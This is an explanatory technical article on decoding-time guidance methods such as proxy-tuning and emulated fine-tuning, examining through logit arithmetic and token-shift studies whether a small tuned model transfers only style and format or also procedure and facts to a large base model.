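# Does decoding-time guidance transfer only style and format, or also task knowledge?

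## What is decoding-time guidance, and what could it transfer?

Decoding-time guidance is a family of methods for changing what a large language model writes without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These methods work during decoding, the stage at which the model produces text, by adjusting the model's scores for the candidate words each time it is about to write one. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called proxy-tuning, which uses two small models, one tuned for the job and the same model before that tuning. At each word, proxy-tuning subtracts the untuned model's scores from the tuned model's scores and adds the result to the large model's scores.

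Decoding-time guidance uses a small tuned model to make a large model behave much as though it had been tuned itself. This is useful because tuning a model with 70 billion weights takes hardware that few groups have, and the owners of private models don't release the weights. A model a tenth of that size needs much less hardware to tune, and often someone has already tuned one and put it online.

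It is less clear what the small model has transferred to the large one. It could be little more than a politer tone, tidy lists, and a habit of declining certain requests. It could also be something a model needs to get a task right, such as a way of working through an arithmetic problem, or facts missing from the large model's training data.

### From scores to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide this computation into two parts. A neural network turns the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and a final matrix turns that list into logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e*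 (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The decoding program either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

Only the gaps between logits affect the token probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which the division then cancels. A gap of 1 between two tokens makes the higher one about 2.7 times as probable as the lower, and a gap of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

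Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and so learns grammar and facts about the world, among other things. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Tuning is further training on much less data. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that people prefer or that a checker finds correct. Task tuning trains the model on a single kind of problem. Some developers also continue pretraining on one domain, such as program code, and use the result as the tuned model in a guidance experiment. The type of tuning used to produce an offset strongly affects what it transfers.

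### The formula

Three models run side by side on the same text. The large base model is the big pretrained model that nobody has tuned to follow instructions. The small tuned model and the small untuned model are the helper after and before its tuning. Write L, T and U for the logits that these three give to the next token. The probabilities of the guided model are then

softmax( L + T − U )

and T − U is the offset. At each step the three models score the whole vocabulary, the program adds and subtracts the three lists entry by entry, softmax turns the result into probabilities, and the chosen token goes back to all three models as part of the text. The models must share a vocabulary, so that the same entry in each list stands for the same token, but as Liu and colleagues point out, the small pair need not belong to the large model's family. In their main experiments all three came from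 Llama 2, the family of open models that Meta released in 2023: the 7-billion-weight Chat model minus the plain 7-billion model steered the plain 13- and 70-billion models. The target for imitation was the directly tuned model, in this case the Chat version at the larger size.

The formula comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which introduced it to keep a model from writing toxic text and to make its output more positive or negative in sentiment. The formula adds the logits of one model, called the expert, and subtracts those of another, called the anti-expert. Much of the later literature keeps these names. *DExperts* also multiplies the difference between the two sets of logits by a strength factor, α, which proxy-tuning in its plain form sets to 1.

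DExperts and proxy-tuning subtract different models, which affects what their guidance can transfer. DExperts tuned its expert on non-toxic online comments and its anti-expert on toxic comments from the same source. Much of what both had learned about online comments therefore cancelled in the subtraction, leaving mostly the difference in toxicity. Proxy-tuning subtracts the small model as it was before tuning, so the offset keeps every change that tuning made, including unwanted ones.

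The other difference is that Liu, Sap and colleagues first filtered the candidates, applying the offset only to tokens that the large base model already found likely. A precaution like this makes sense because, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, when two models both give a token a minute probability, the difference between the logarithms can be huge but meaningless. But the filter also limits guidance to choosing among continuations that the large base model already found likely. The plain proxy-tuning formula has no filter, so a big enough offset can lift a token from the very bottom of the ranking.

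Later papers have put the same arithmetic to new uses. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chat model with a small model tuned for long step-by-step reasoning. *OGLS-SD* (2026) uses the same base-plus-difference form with one model, which is given correct solutions in one condition and incorrect ones in the other.

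The offset changes with the context because the small models process the text again at each step. A fixed bias is cruder and adds the same number to a given token's logit everywhere. According to *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), a fixed bias can reproduce the ideal correction exactly only if that correction favours the same tokens over the same others at every point in every text. For example, an offset can raise the logit of "Thank" at the start of a reply and leave it unchanged in the middle of a calculation, whereas a fixed bias would raise it in both places.

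The three terms can also be grouped differently:

L + (T − U) = T + (L − U)

The left side describes the large base model, corrected by the change that tuning made to the small one. The right side describes the small tuned model, corrected by the contrast between a large and a small pretrained model. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) used that contrast to choose tokens, preferring those whose probability under the large model most exceeds their probability under the small one, among tokens that are plausible under the large model. Since the two sides are equal, no measurement of the guided model's output can favour one description over the other. Someone who sees a correct fact in a guided answer may credit the large base model, or may say that the small tuned model wrote the answer and the contrast supplied what pretraining at larger scale adds. An article that reports that guidance "gave" a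 model something is therefore using one of two equivalent descriptions.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the same formula from reinforcement learning and named it emulated fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. In the optimal tuned model, the probability of a response is proportional to its pretrained probability times the exponential of the reward divided by the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had rearranged this equation to recover the reward from the two models. The logarithm of the tuned probability over the pretrained one equals the scaled reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. So one can treat any tuned model as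 if it had been trained on that reward, even if its developers used none. This is the implicit reward, and the offset is its token-by-token form. Emulated fine-tuning applies the small model's implicit reward to the large base model. Mitchell and colleagues attribute pretraining knowledge to the base probabilities and the capabilities gained from tuning to the reward. This split holds by construction, so if tuning taught the small model a new fact, that fact would be part of the "reward", along with any changes in style.

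### What the offset does to a choice between two tokens

Take two candidates, *a* and *b*. The log-odds of *a* over *b* is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Softmax divides both by the same total, so the total drops out of the ratio, and the log-odds is simply the gap between the two logits. For the guided model, whose logits are G = L + T − U, the gap is

G(a) − G(b) = [L(a) − L(b)] + [(T(a) − T(b)) − (U(a) − U(b))]

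The guided log-odds equal the large base model's log-odds (the first bracket on the right) plus the change that tuning made to the small model's log-odds (the second bracket). This holds exactly for any pair of tokens at any point in a text.

An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose a user has asked a question and only three tokens could plausibly begin the reply: one that starts a correct answer (fact A), one that starts a wrong answer (fact B), and "Thank", as in "Thank you for your question". Chat tuning has greatly raised the small model's score for "Thank" and barely changed its scores for the other two.

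| Token | Large base logit | Probability before | Offset | Guided logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 3.0 | 82% | +0.1 | 3.1 | 28% |
| Fact B | 1.0 | 11% | +0.1 | 1.1 | 4% |
| "Thank" | 0.5 | 7% | +3.5 | 4.0 | 68% |

The reply now most likely opens with a courtesy. Both answers have become less probable, since the total must be 100%, but by the same proportion, so A is still 7.4 times as probable as B. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) derives the same pattern for reward training. When only one option is rewarded, the best attainable model raises that option's log-odds and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others the same.

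The table does not show the small model's own preference between A and B, which may well be wrong. The small model may have scored B far above A both before and after tuning, but if tuning did not change that preference, it cancels when the program subtracts U from T. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two possible cities. The small tuned model favours the cities over the year, but does not identify which city is right. Tuning has therefore added a preference for places over years, and that is enough for the large base model to answer correctly because it already favours the right city.

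Suppose we change only the small tuned model, training it on documents that assert B, so that the offsets are +0.1 for A, +3.0 for B and +0.1 for "Thank". The guided logits become 3.1, 4.0 and 0.6, and B takes about 69% of the probability against 28% for A. The formula treats this offset, which concerns a fact, the same way as the earlier one, which concerned a courtesy. It transfers whatever tuning changed, so if an experiment finds that guidance moved only style, the reason must be what tuning did to the small model or how strongly the large one favored its original answers.

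How strongly the large base model prefers A matters because, under greedy decoding, an offset changes the answer only if it overcomes A's lead over B. Here A leads by 2.0, so an offset that favours B by less than 2.0 leaves the answer unchanged. If A led by only 0.3, a small offset could change the answer to B. The same offset can therefore do nothing where the large base model is confident and decide the answer where it is unsure. This can help or hurt, since the offset may reflect real information from the tuning data or just noise from a weaker model.

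The identity also shows what guidance assumes. The directly tuned model's log-odds equal those of the large base model plus the change that tuning would have made to the large model. Guidance replaces that change with the small model's, so the two results agree exactly when tuning shifts both models' log-odds by the same amount. That is a reasonable guess for "Thank" but a less certain one for a step in a hard proof, where the small model may never have learned what the large one could have.

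The identity applies only when comparing tokens that follow the same text. If the guided model writes "Thank" where the unguided model would have written something else, their later tokens follow different text, and the odds between A and B three sentences later may change. Even the offset on a single token can reflect such later effects. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a model optimally tuned toward a reward, the log-ratio at one token contains both the reward for that token and the change in expected future reward. A high offset on "Let" at the start of a solution could therefore come from a preference for the phrase "Let us" or for the worked solution that tends to follow it.

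### Four things that might be transferred

Asking whether guidance transfers "only style" requires specifying what else it could transfer. Four candidates cover most cases in the literature.

Style is the tone, politeness and caution of a response, and the words that open and connect its sentences. A token such as "However" or a phrase such as "Here are" shapes a response without stating any part of the answer.

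Output format is the form an answer must take for a task or a grading program. Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a small model on school arithmetic problems whose solutions all put the final result after four hash signs. This convention is arbitrary, so a model could not infer it from general knowledge. But if the model does not follow it, a program that scans for the answer may not find one.

Procedure is a way of reaching the answer. In one problem from the same collection, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The plain 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered "$16". With guidance from the small chat model, it subtracted the three and the four, multiplied the remaining nine by two, and reached the correct answer, $18.

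Facts are claims about the world, such as who won an election or what arguments a programming function takes. In another experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small model further on news articles and used it to steer OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They tested the steered model on multiple-choice questions about events after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended. They hoped the offset would contain facts about those events.

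Task knowledge ordinarily means procedure and facts together. The categories overlap. For example, writing out the steps of a sum looks like a format but works as a procedure, because the model uses each written step to compute the next.

A changed answer also doesn't prove that the offset transferred a fact. Liu, Han and colleagues show the logits for the question "Who really caused 9/11?", where the large base model gives weight to both the true answer and a conspiracy theory, and the offset pushes it towards the truth. By the identity, tuning must have shifted the odds between these two claims in the small model. But the small model hardly needed chat tuning to learn who carried out the attacks. More plausibly, it learned not to repeat conspiracy theories, and that general habit selects the true answer from what pretraining had already supplied. Researchers call this elicitation, which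 means getting a model to show an ability or knowledge it already has. The duck problem raises the same doubt about procedures, since the large base model may already have been able to subtract but had no prompting to write the subtraction down.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which kinds of format to use when it talks to people. If this is right, chat tuning almost entirely elicits what the model already has. The paper also reported an experiment in which tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples produced a capable assistant.

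If the hypothesis holds, the offset from a small chat model should consist mostly of style and format, though it is unclear whether a habit of working step by step counts as a capability or as a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticizes this vagueness and notes that critics have made use of the undefined terms. The hypothesis also covers only alignment, the tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It makes no prediction about a small model trained further on a large amount of code or on last year's news, although the formula can add that model's offset just as easily.

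## How do researchers find shifted tokens and sort style from substance?

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a model should choose the same token before and after chat tuning at most positions, and the exceptions should mostly be tokens that set tone or structure. Anyone with both versions of an open model can check this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) did so for Llama 2 and its Chat version, among other pairs, and several later papers use the same method.

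This experiment compares a base model with its aligned version, which is the same model after instruction tuning and, in some cases, reinforcement learning. It doesn't use a small model to steer a large one, but researchers could rank a guided model's tokens in the same way and would face the same problems in interpreting the result.

### Looking up the aligned model's choice in the base model's ranking

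The aligned model first answers a user's question by greedy decoding. For each position in the answer, the base model is given the question and the answer up to that point, and computes probabilities for the next token. The researchers sort the vocabulary by those probabilities. The aligned model's chosen token has a place in that list, which is called its base rank.

Suppose the answer begins "Thank you for asking". Given only the question, the base model may rank "Thank" fortieth among possible next tokens, but once "Thank" is added, it very probably ranks "you" first. Opening with this courtesy therefore adds one shifted position to the count, followed by mostly unshifted ones.

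Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is worse than 3. They reason that sampling from the base model would still be likely to produce its second or third choice, but rather unlikely to produce anything lower. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The remaining 7.8% is slightly more than the 5–7% they report for three pairs of 7-billion-weight models. Tuning included reinforcement learning from human preferences in one of those pairs, Llama 2 and its Chat version. The other two (Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct) had only supervised tuning, yet the shares and the frequent shifted words were similar. *Nudging* (2024) extends the rank analysis to models as large as the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and reports more disagreement where the base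 model is uncertain.

The shifted words mostly fit the hypothesis. "Thank", "Hello", "glad" and "Great", as in "Great question", make an answer friendly. "Here", "including" and "1" open lists. "However", "Instead", "sorry", "cannot" and the fragment "apolog" introduce warnings and refusals, and the fragment "Rem" begins "Remember" in a closing reminder. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in the answer came from pretraining.

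They also found that the two models grow more alike as the answer goes on. The average base rank of the aligned model's tokens fell below 5 soon after the fifth token. The base model's probability for those tokens kept rising and was close to 1 near the end.

### Other ways to measure a change

Ranks show the order of the tokens but not the differences in probability between them. In the previous section's invented example, guidance raised "Thank" from 7% to 68%. "Thank" was third in the base model's list, so this position counts as marginal, although the reply now opens quite differently. In the variant where the offset favoured the false fact B, the guided model answers B, which was second in the base list, so this position is also marginal. A tuned model can therefore replace a true answer with a false one that was the base model's second choice, and the change will not appear in the count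 of shifted positions or in lists of shifted words.

The reverse error occurs when the base model has many nearly equally likely options. Suppose ten ways of starting a sentence each have a probability of about 10%. Tuning that raises the eighth most likely from 9.5% to 12% can make it the aligned model's first choice. The method then records a shift, though the probabilities have barely changed.

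Researchers have several alternatives, which the table below applies to the "Thank" example. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best known. For two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log[ P(v) / Q(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Total variation distance is simpler:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ | P(v) − Q(v) |

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any single token or group of tokens.

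| Measure | What it computes | Value in the "Thank" example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | The chosen token's place in the base model's list | 3 | How far apart the probabilities are |
| Top-1 disagreement | Whether the two models' most probable tokens differ | Yes | Any change that leaves the same token in front |
| Change in probability | The chosen token's probability after tuning minus its probability before | +0.62 | Movement among all the other tokens |
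| KL divergence | The average log-ratio of the probabilities, weighted by one of the models | 1.24 or 0.85, depending on which model supplies the weights | Typical positions, when a few extreme ratios dominate an average |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The average KL divergence of each model from an equal mixture of the two | 0.23, out of a possible 0.69 | Differences between extreme shifts, which all lie near the maximum |
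| Total variation distance | Half the sum of all changes in probability | 0.62 | Large relative changes in tiny probabilities |

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team prefers Jensen–Shannon divergence to KL divergence because the Jensen–Shannon value is the same whichever model comes first, and its upper limit keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average. Jensen–Shannon divergence also works when researchers have kept only each model's most probable tokens. KL divergence may be undefined in that case, because a token on one list can be missing from the other and so have a probability of zero.

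Their results also show that a rank cut-off can miss substantial changes. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and looked at positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1. At about 30% of these positions, the trained model's most likely token was already the base model's most likely token. It was among the base model's top three at over 80% of them for a training recipe called DAPO, and at over 90% for SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, most of the positions that this training changed substantially would not count as shifted.

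None of the six measures takes meaning into account. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from "Let's" to "Let us" gets the same score as shifting ten points from one city to another in an answer about a birthplace.

### What the shared text hides

The 77.7% means that the base model would usually choose the same next token as the aligned model after reading everything the aligned model has written so far. It does not mean that the base model would have written three quarters of the answer unaided. Lin and colleagues note that base models, given only a question, tend to repeat it, invent further questions or add loosely related context.

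This matters particularly for procedure. Suppose that, in the arithmetic problem about the ducks, the aligned model has just written that the woman has 16 − 3 − 4 eggs left to sell. Almost any language model will rank "9" as the most likely next token, so the method counts that position as unshifted. The choice of subtraction came earlier, perhaps at a single token such as "First" or "To". A word list would classify that token as style, and the arithmetic that followed from it would count as something the base model could already do.

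At many other positions, the preceding text almost determines the next token, as it does once a model has written the first piece of "Chihuahua". In *Sparse but Critical*, the base model was already confident at most positions with little divergence, and numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions were common there. Such positions raise the rate of agreement between any two fluent models.

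*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, which are tuned to write out long chains of steps before they answer. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, read solutions written by the larger one, with 32 billion, and predicted each next token. Its predictions matched the larger model's tokens 89% of the time. Yet when each model wrote its own solutions to questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, their final answers differed 45% of the time, and the smaller model's accuracy was lower by a factor of 4.8. By this standard, agreement at 78% of positions is weak evidence that two models know the same things.

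The shared text may also explain part of the convergence that Lin and colleagues saw. By the hundredth token, the base model is continuing a hundred tokens of polite, well-organized prose, and pretraining taught it to match the style of the text it continues. But the convergence isn't universal. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, measured top-1 disagreement between a 32-billion-weight reasoning model and two smaller models without reasoning training. Disagreement fell to about 20% of positions early in the response, then climbed back to around 30%. The models differed greatly in size as well as in training, but disagreement stayed low throughout when the smaller model was also a reasoning model, so size alone can't explain the rebound.

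An analysis that follows the aligned model's answer doesn't include the errors the base model would have made in its own answer, so it can't show whether the aligned model would have corrected them. Greedy decoding also leaves out other answers the aligned model is likely to give. If the aligned model gives 51% probability to one opening and 49% to another, the method ranks only the first, though users who sample from the model would see both about equally often.

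### Why a list of words is not enough

After finding the shifted positions, researchers have to classify the tokens there. They usually count the frequent ones and display them as a list or a word cloud, where more prominent words appear larger. Readers can then quickly see whether the words look like style or substance. This method classifies tokens by type, so every occurrence of "However" goes in the same category, regardless of its role in the sentence.

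Several of the most common shifted tokens can be style or substance, depending on context. "Cannot" opens a refusal in "I cannot help with that", but states a fact in "a triangle cannot have two right angles". "Therefore" may just introduce a conclusion that the previous sentence already reached, or it may commit the model to concluding now instead of checking its work. "To find the profit" can be a stock phrase, or it can lead the model to calculate a different quantity than the untuned model would have. The numeral "1" can start a list or be part of a sum, so Lin and colleagues print a full stop in brackets after it to show which use they mean.

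The Qwen Pilot Team found the same problem with the word "the". It was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but across all its occurrences, the two models nearly always agreed on it. They conclude that a token's identity is not enough to characterize a shift, and that its role in the reasoning probably matters more.

Different groups also sort near-synonyms differently. Lin and colleagues count "However" as a stylistic token. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on mathematics and classed "But" and "So" as logical words. Reinforcement learning had shifted these words, which they take as a sign that it targets what the task needs. Li and colleagues found "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively" at the top of their own list and described them as stylistic "thinking cues", but still concluded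 from the persistent disagreement that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction-following. "Wait" may well be a verbal habit, but it may also be the point at which a model goes back and finds its mistake, and its frequency in a word cloud doesn't help to distinguish the two.

The way researchers size words in the word cloud also distorts how important each token looks. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same rank categories to a different kind of training, continued pretraining on a specialist domain, and sizes each word by its base rank divided by its rank in the trained model. Under greedy decoding, the chosen token always ranks first in the trained model, so the ratio equals the base rank. A token that the base model ranked very low therefore looks more important than one it ranked second, even if moving the second-ranked token to first changed more answers.

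### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the rank method to compare two ways of training a model to reason. They rewrote programming-contest tasks as everyday word problems, ran a correct program on each, and had a language model turn the program's intermediate results into a step-by-step solution. Supervised tuning trained the model to reproduce solutions like these. The other method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, a program scored them against the known result, and training made the better-scoring answers more probable. The table shows their results alongside the Llama 2 figures.

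| Training | Base rank 1 | Base rank 2–3 | Base rank worse than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning of Llama 2 (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The gap between the two methods depends heavily on the cut-off. Supervised tuning altered about four times as many positions as GRPO if every change of the top token counts, and more than twenty times as many if only ranks worse than 3 count.

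Zhang and colleagues also see different kinds of words in the word clouds for supervised tuning and GRPO. The supervised tuning cloud features terms such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", which they read as a sign that the model had partly learned the phrasing of its training data. The GRPO cloud features "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". They argue that these words relate to calculation, constraint tracking and decision-making, and that GRPO changed how the model reasons more than how it sounds.

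The shares are informative, but the word clouds are too weak to support that argument. The supervised cloud includes "algorithm", "sequence" and "pairs", which would fit the calculation category at least as well as "original" and "real", two words that Zhang and colleagues list among GRPO's reasoning words. A cloud also omits the word that the base model would have written. If "sum" replaced "total", only the wording changed, but if it replaced "difference", the model performed a different operation. The GRPO cloud also covers only 0.2% of positions. It leaves out another 4.8%, where the new top token was the base model's second or third choice. Going by *Sparse but Critical*, most of the substantial changes from reinforcement learning are likely to be in that 4.8%.

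The starting model also matters. All three models in *The Imitation Game* had already been instruction-tuned or trained on a reasoning model's output, so they already wrote like assistants, and GRPO would probably add few greetings or disclaimers. The appendix that reports the shares does not identify which model they describe.

Huan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, a purely pretrained model, and found a similar contrast. They used mathematics problems to train versions of it, either on a larger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning. Tokens chosen by the reinforcement-learning version had moved an average of 0.98 places from their rank in the base model, compared with 10.6 places for one of the supervised versions. The KL divergences from the base model on a set of mathematics problems were 0.084 and 0.372, respectively. *SRFT* (2025) reports the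 same pattern for a smaller Qwen model, using the change-in-probability measure. The changes from reinforcement learning cluster near zero, while those from supervised tuning are much larger.

The way the methods work partly explains this contrast. Supervised tuning pushes a model towards text from another source, including words the model would rarely have chosen. GRPO can reward only answers the model itself has produced, so it mostly strengthens tokens that were already fairly likely. A small share of shifted tokens therefore does not imply a small gain in ability. On 60 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' GRPO training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, from 15.6% to 28.3%. Supervised tuning, which generally shifts more tokens, raised it only to 16.7%.

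### Sorting tokens by what follows them

Researchers can also let the text continue from a word and see what changes, rather than judging the word by its appearance. Ideally people would judge the changes, but Fu and colleagues consider human labels too expensive for single tokens, so they used a language model instead.

In one study, researchers looked at each point where a small and a large reasoning model preferred different tokens. They made two copies of the text, one with each token, and had the large model finish the sentence in both. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compared the two sentences and labeled the disagreement neutral if they differed only in expression, or divergent if the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed. For example, it labeled "Let's think step by step" and "Let us think about it step by step" neutral. It labeled divergent a case in which the large model was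 about to call a square hard to compute and rewrite the expression, while the small model began to state a value outright.

The models disagreed on 10.8% of 7.6 million tokens. A little under half of these disagreements, 4.9% of all tokens, changed the meaning of the text and were labeled divergent. The share of divergent tokens ranged from 2.8% in mathematics to 9.7% in question answering. To check the labels, Fu and colleagues generated text with the small model and used the large model's token only where the judge had found a divergence. This combination solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the large model could solve alone, which suggests that the judge missed few differences that mattered.

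These percentages don't carry over to chat tuning, because they come from comparing a small reasoning model with a large one rather than a base model with its aligned version. The judge also evaluates the text only to the end of the sentence, so it would accept a harmless-looking word that causes an error in the argument a paragraph later. But the procedure would work on any pair of models, and it could distinguish "cannot" in a refusal from "cannot" in a theorem.

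*Sparse but Critical* checks final answers instead of using a judge. One model writes a solution to a competition problem, and wherever its divergence from a second model exceeds a threshold, the second model supplies the next token. The Qwen Pilot Team ran this in both directions and counted correct answers. When the base model writes most of the solution, the test also avoids relying on the trained model's text. Putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy, even though most of the replacements were plausible and many meant the same to a human reader as the originals. Anyone sorting those tokens by eye would have called the difference stylistic. The test only works on problems with a checkable answer, so it can't show whether the greetings and caveats that make up much of Lin and colleagues' lists are only style.

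## Which tokens does a small tuned model change in a large base model?

Liu and colleagues applied a similar token analysis to their guided Llama 2 models, comparing the next-token probabilities with and without the offset.

How often the offset changed the most probable token depended on the request. It did so at 13.5% of positions on GSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, and at 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions. The share was 18.0% on TruthfulQA, whose questions often invite a popular misconception. It was highest, at 24.6%, on ToxiGen, where each prompt is a list of hateful statements that the model should decline to continue. In Lin and colleagues' data, direct tuning of Llama 2 changed the top token at 22.3% of positions, so guidance and direct tuning change the top token about equally often, though the prompts differed.

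The small tuned model changed tokens most often at the start of an answer. But guiding only the first few tokens had limited effect, because the large base model then tended to go back to repeating itself endlessly. When asked for actors who began on Broadway, for example, the unguided 13-billion-weight model wrote half a sentence and then repeated the question until it ran out of space.

### The two sides of an equation

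Liu and colleagues also measured how far each token moved, using the 13-billion-weight model. Their measure is the chosen token's change in probability:

Δ = p_guided(x) − p_base(x)

where x is the guided model's most probable token. Δ can be negative, when the offset leaves the same token on top but makes it less probable.

For GSM, Liu and colleagues extracted every equation from the guided model's solutions, such as "16 − 3 = 13", and averaged Δ separately over the tokens on each side of the equals sign. The average was 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, a difference far too large to be chance. They infer that guidance contributes more to formulating reasoning steps than to generating factual statements.

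The left side of an equation contains most of the decisions. There the model chooses which numbers to use and whether to add, subtract or multiply them, so a shift can be a change in procedure. Liu and colleagues accept this and conclude that instruction tuning mainly influences "reasoning and style". In their introduction, however, they describe the same finding as consistent with evidence that alignment mainly affects style rather than knowledge. That summary leaves out reasoning, which their own analysis includes among the things transferred.

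The 0.131 average is an imperfect measure of reasoning, though. Dollar signs, commas and two different multiplication signs all counted as equation symbols, so a change of notation would also raise the average. Some of the shift may come from deciding to write out a calculation at all. For example, the guided answer to the duck problem opens with 16 × 1 = 16, which is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. Δ also doesn't measure whether the chosen token is right. The guided model solved only 26.4% of the GSM problems, so many of these equations must come from failed solutions.

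The right-hand figure is weaker evidence still. The left side of an equation nearly determines the result, so Δ has little room to grow, since it cannot exceed the probability that the base model gives to other tokens. As an invented example, suppose guidance raises the probability of the correct result from 94% to 99.6%. Δ is only 0.056, but the chance of an error falls from 6% to 0.4%. On the left, a rise from 60% to 73.1% gives a larger Δ of 0.131 but removes only about a third of the chance of choosing another token. A small average Δ on the right is therefore compatible with a large improvement in arithmetic. A better test would compare positions where the base model assigned the same starting probability, or count wrong results with and without the offset.

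Llama 2 could get the right side of an equation wrong. Liu and colleagues also steered the 13-billion-weight model with a small model tuned on GSM solutions, and the steered model's answer to the duck problem included 13 − 28 = 15. The left side was already wrong because the model had multiplied the four muffin eggs by seven, and the right side was missing a minus sign. The answer followed the layout of the training solutions but arrived at $30 instead of $18.

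A model can compute the result of a subtraction from the numbers in its context, so the result isn't a fact in the same sense as a cellist's birthplace. The equation test therefore has little bearing on whether guidance transfers knowledge about the world.

### The words that guidance promoted most

For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues looked for the words whose probability rose most from the large base model to the guided model. The table groups the top ten words by what each one does in its most common context.

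| Role in the answer | Promoted words, with their most common context |
|---|---|
| Opening or connecting sentences | "Here" (Here are some of), "Additionally" (Additionally, it is important), "While" (While some people may), "It" (It's important to) |
| Rejecting a claim | "There" (There is no scientific), "common" (is a common myth) |
| Declining to answer | "provide" (I cannot provide), "personal" (I don't have personal) |
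| Adding a qualification or moral advice | "several" (depending on several factors), "respect" (is important to respect) |

Liu and colleagues describe all ten as stylistic. That description fits "Additionally", but "is a common myth" means that a claim is false, which is often the answer to a TruthfulQA question. Like the word clouds for directly tuned models, the list omits the words that the promoted ones replaced, so it does not show whether "common" reversed an answer or only reworded "is a myth".

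A more serious limitation is that the list covers only words that occur at least 100 times in the answers. A word used once per answer would have to appear in about one in eight of the 817 answers. "Here" can be that common, but a name or figure that answers a single question almost never is. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the guided model added that they are rich in protein and fiber, which the unguided model had not mentioned. Even if the offset had raised the probability of "protein" from 1% to 99% in that answer, the word would be far too rare to qualify. The cut-off sensibly keeps one-off oddities out of an average, but it also guarantees a list of general-purpose words.

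The list may reflect a prompt as well as tuning. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues gave the small tuned model, but not the other two models, a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the question. They instructed the model to be respectful and safe, to explain when a question makes no sense, and not to share false information. The offset therefore combines the effects of chat tuning and this prompt. Either would likely produce phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "is important to respect". Repeating the analysis without the system prompt would separate the two effects.

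### Comparing the guided model with the small tuned model

Mitchell and colleagues made the opposite comparison. They started with the small tuned model and used total variation distance to find tokens whose probabilities changed when they combined that model with the two pretrained models.

One example is an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower. Most token probabilities barely changed, including those in the cheerful greeting and the closing offer of further help. One of the two marked changes was in the calorie figure, "25-27", where adding the large model's knowledge made "7" more likely and "9" less likely as the final digit. The other was in a list of things that affect the calorie count, where "weight" became more likely and "fresh" less likely. Both changes concern the answer's content, the second because a cauliflower's calorie count depends on its weight and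 not its freshness.

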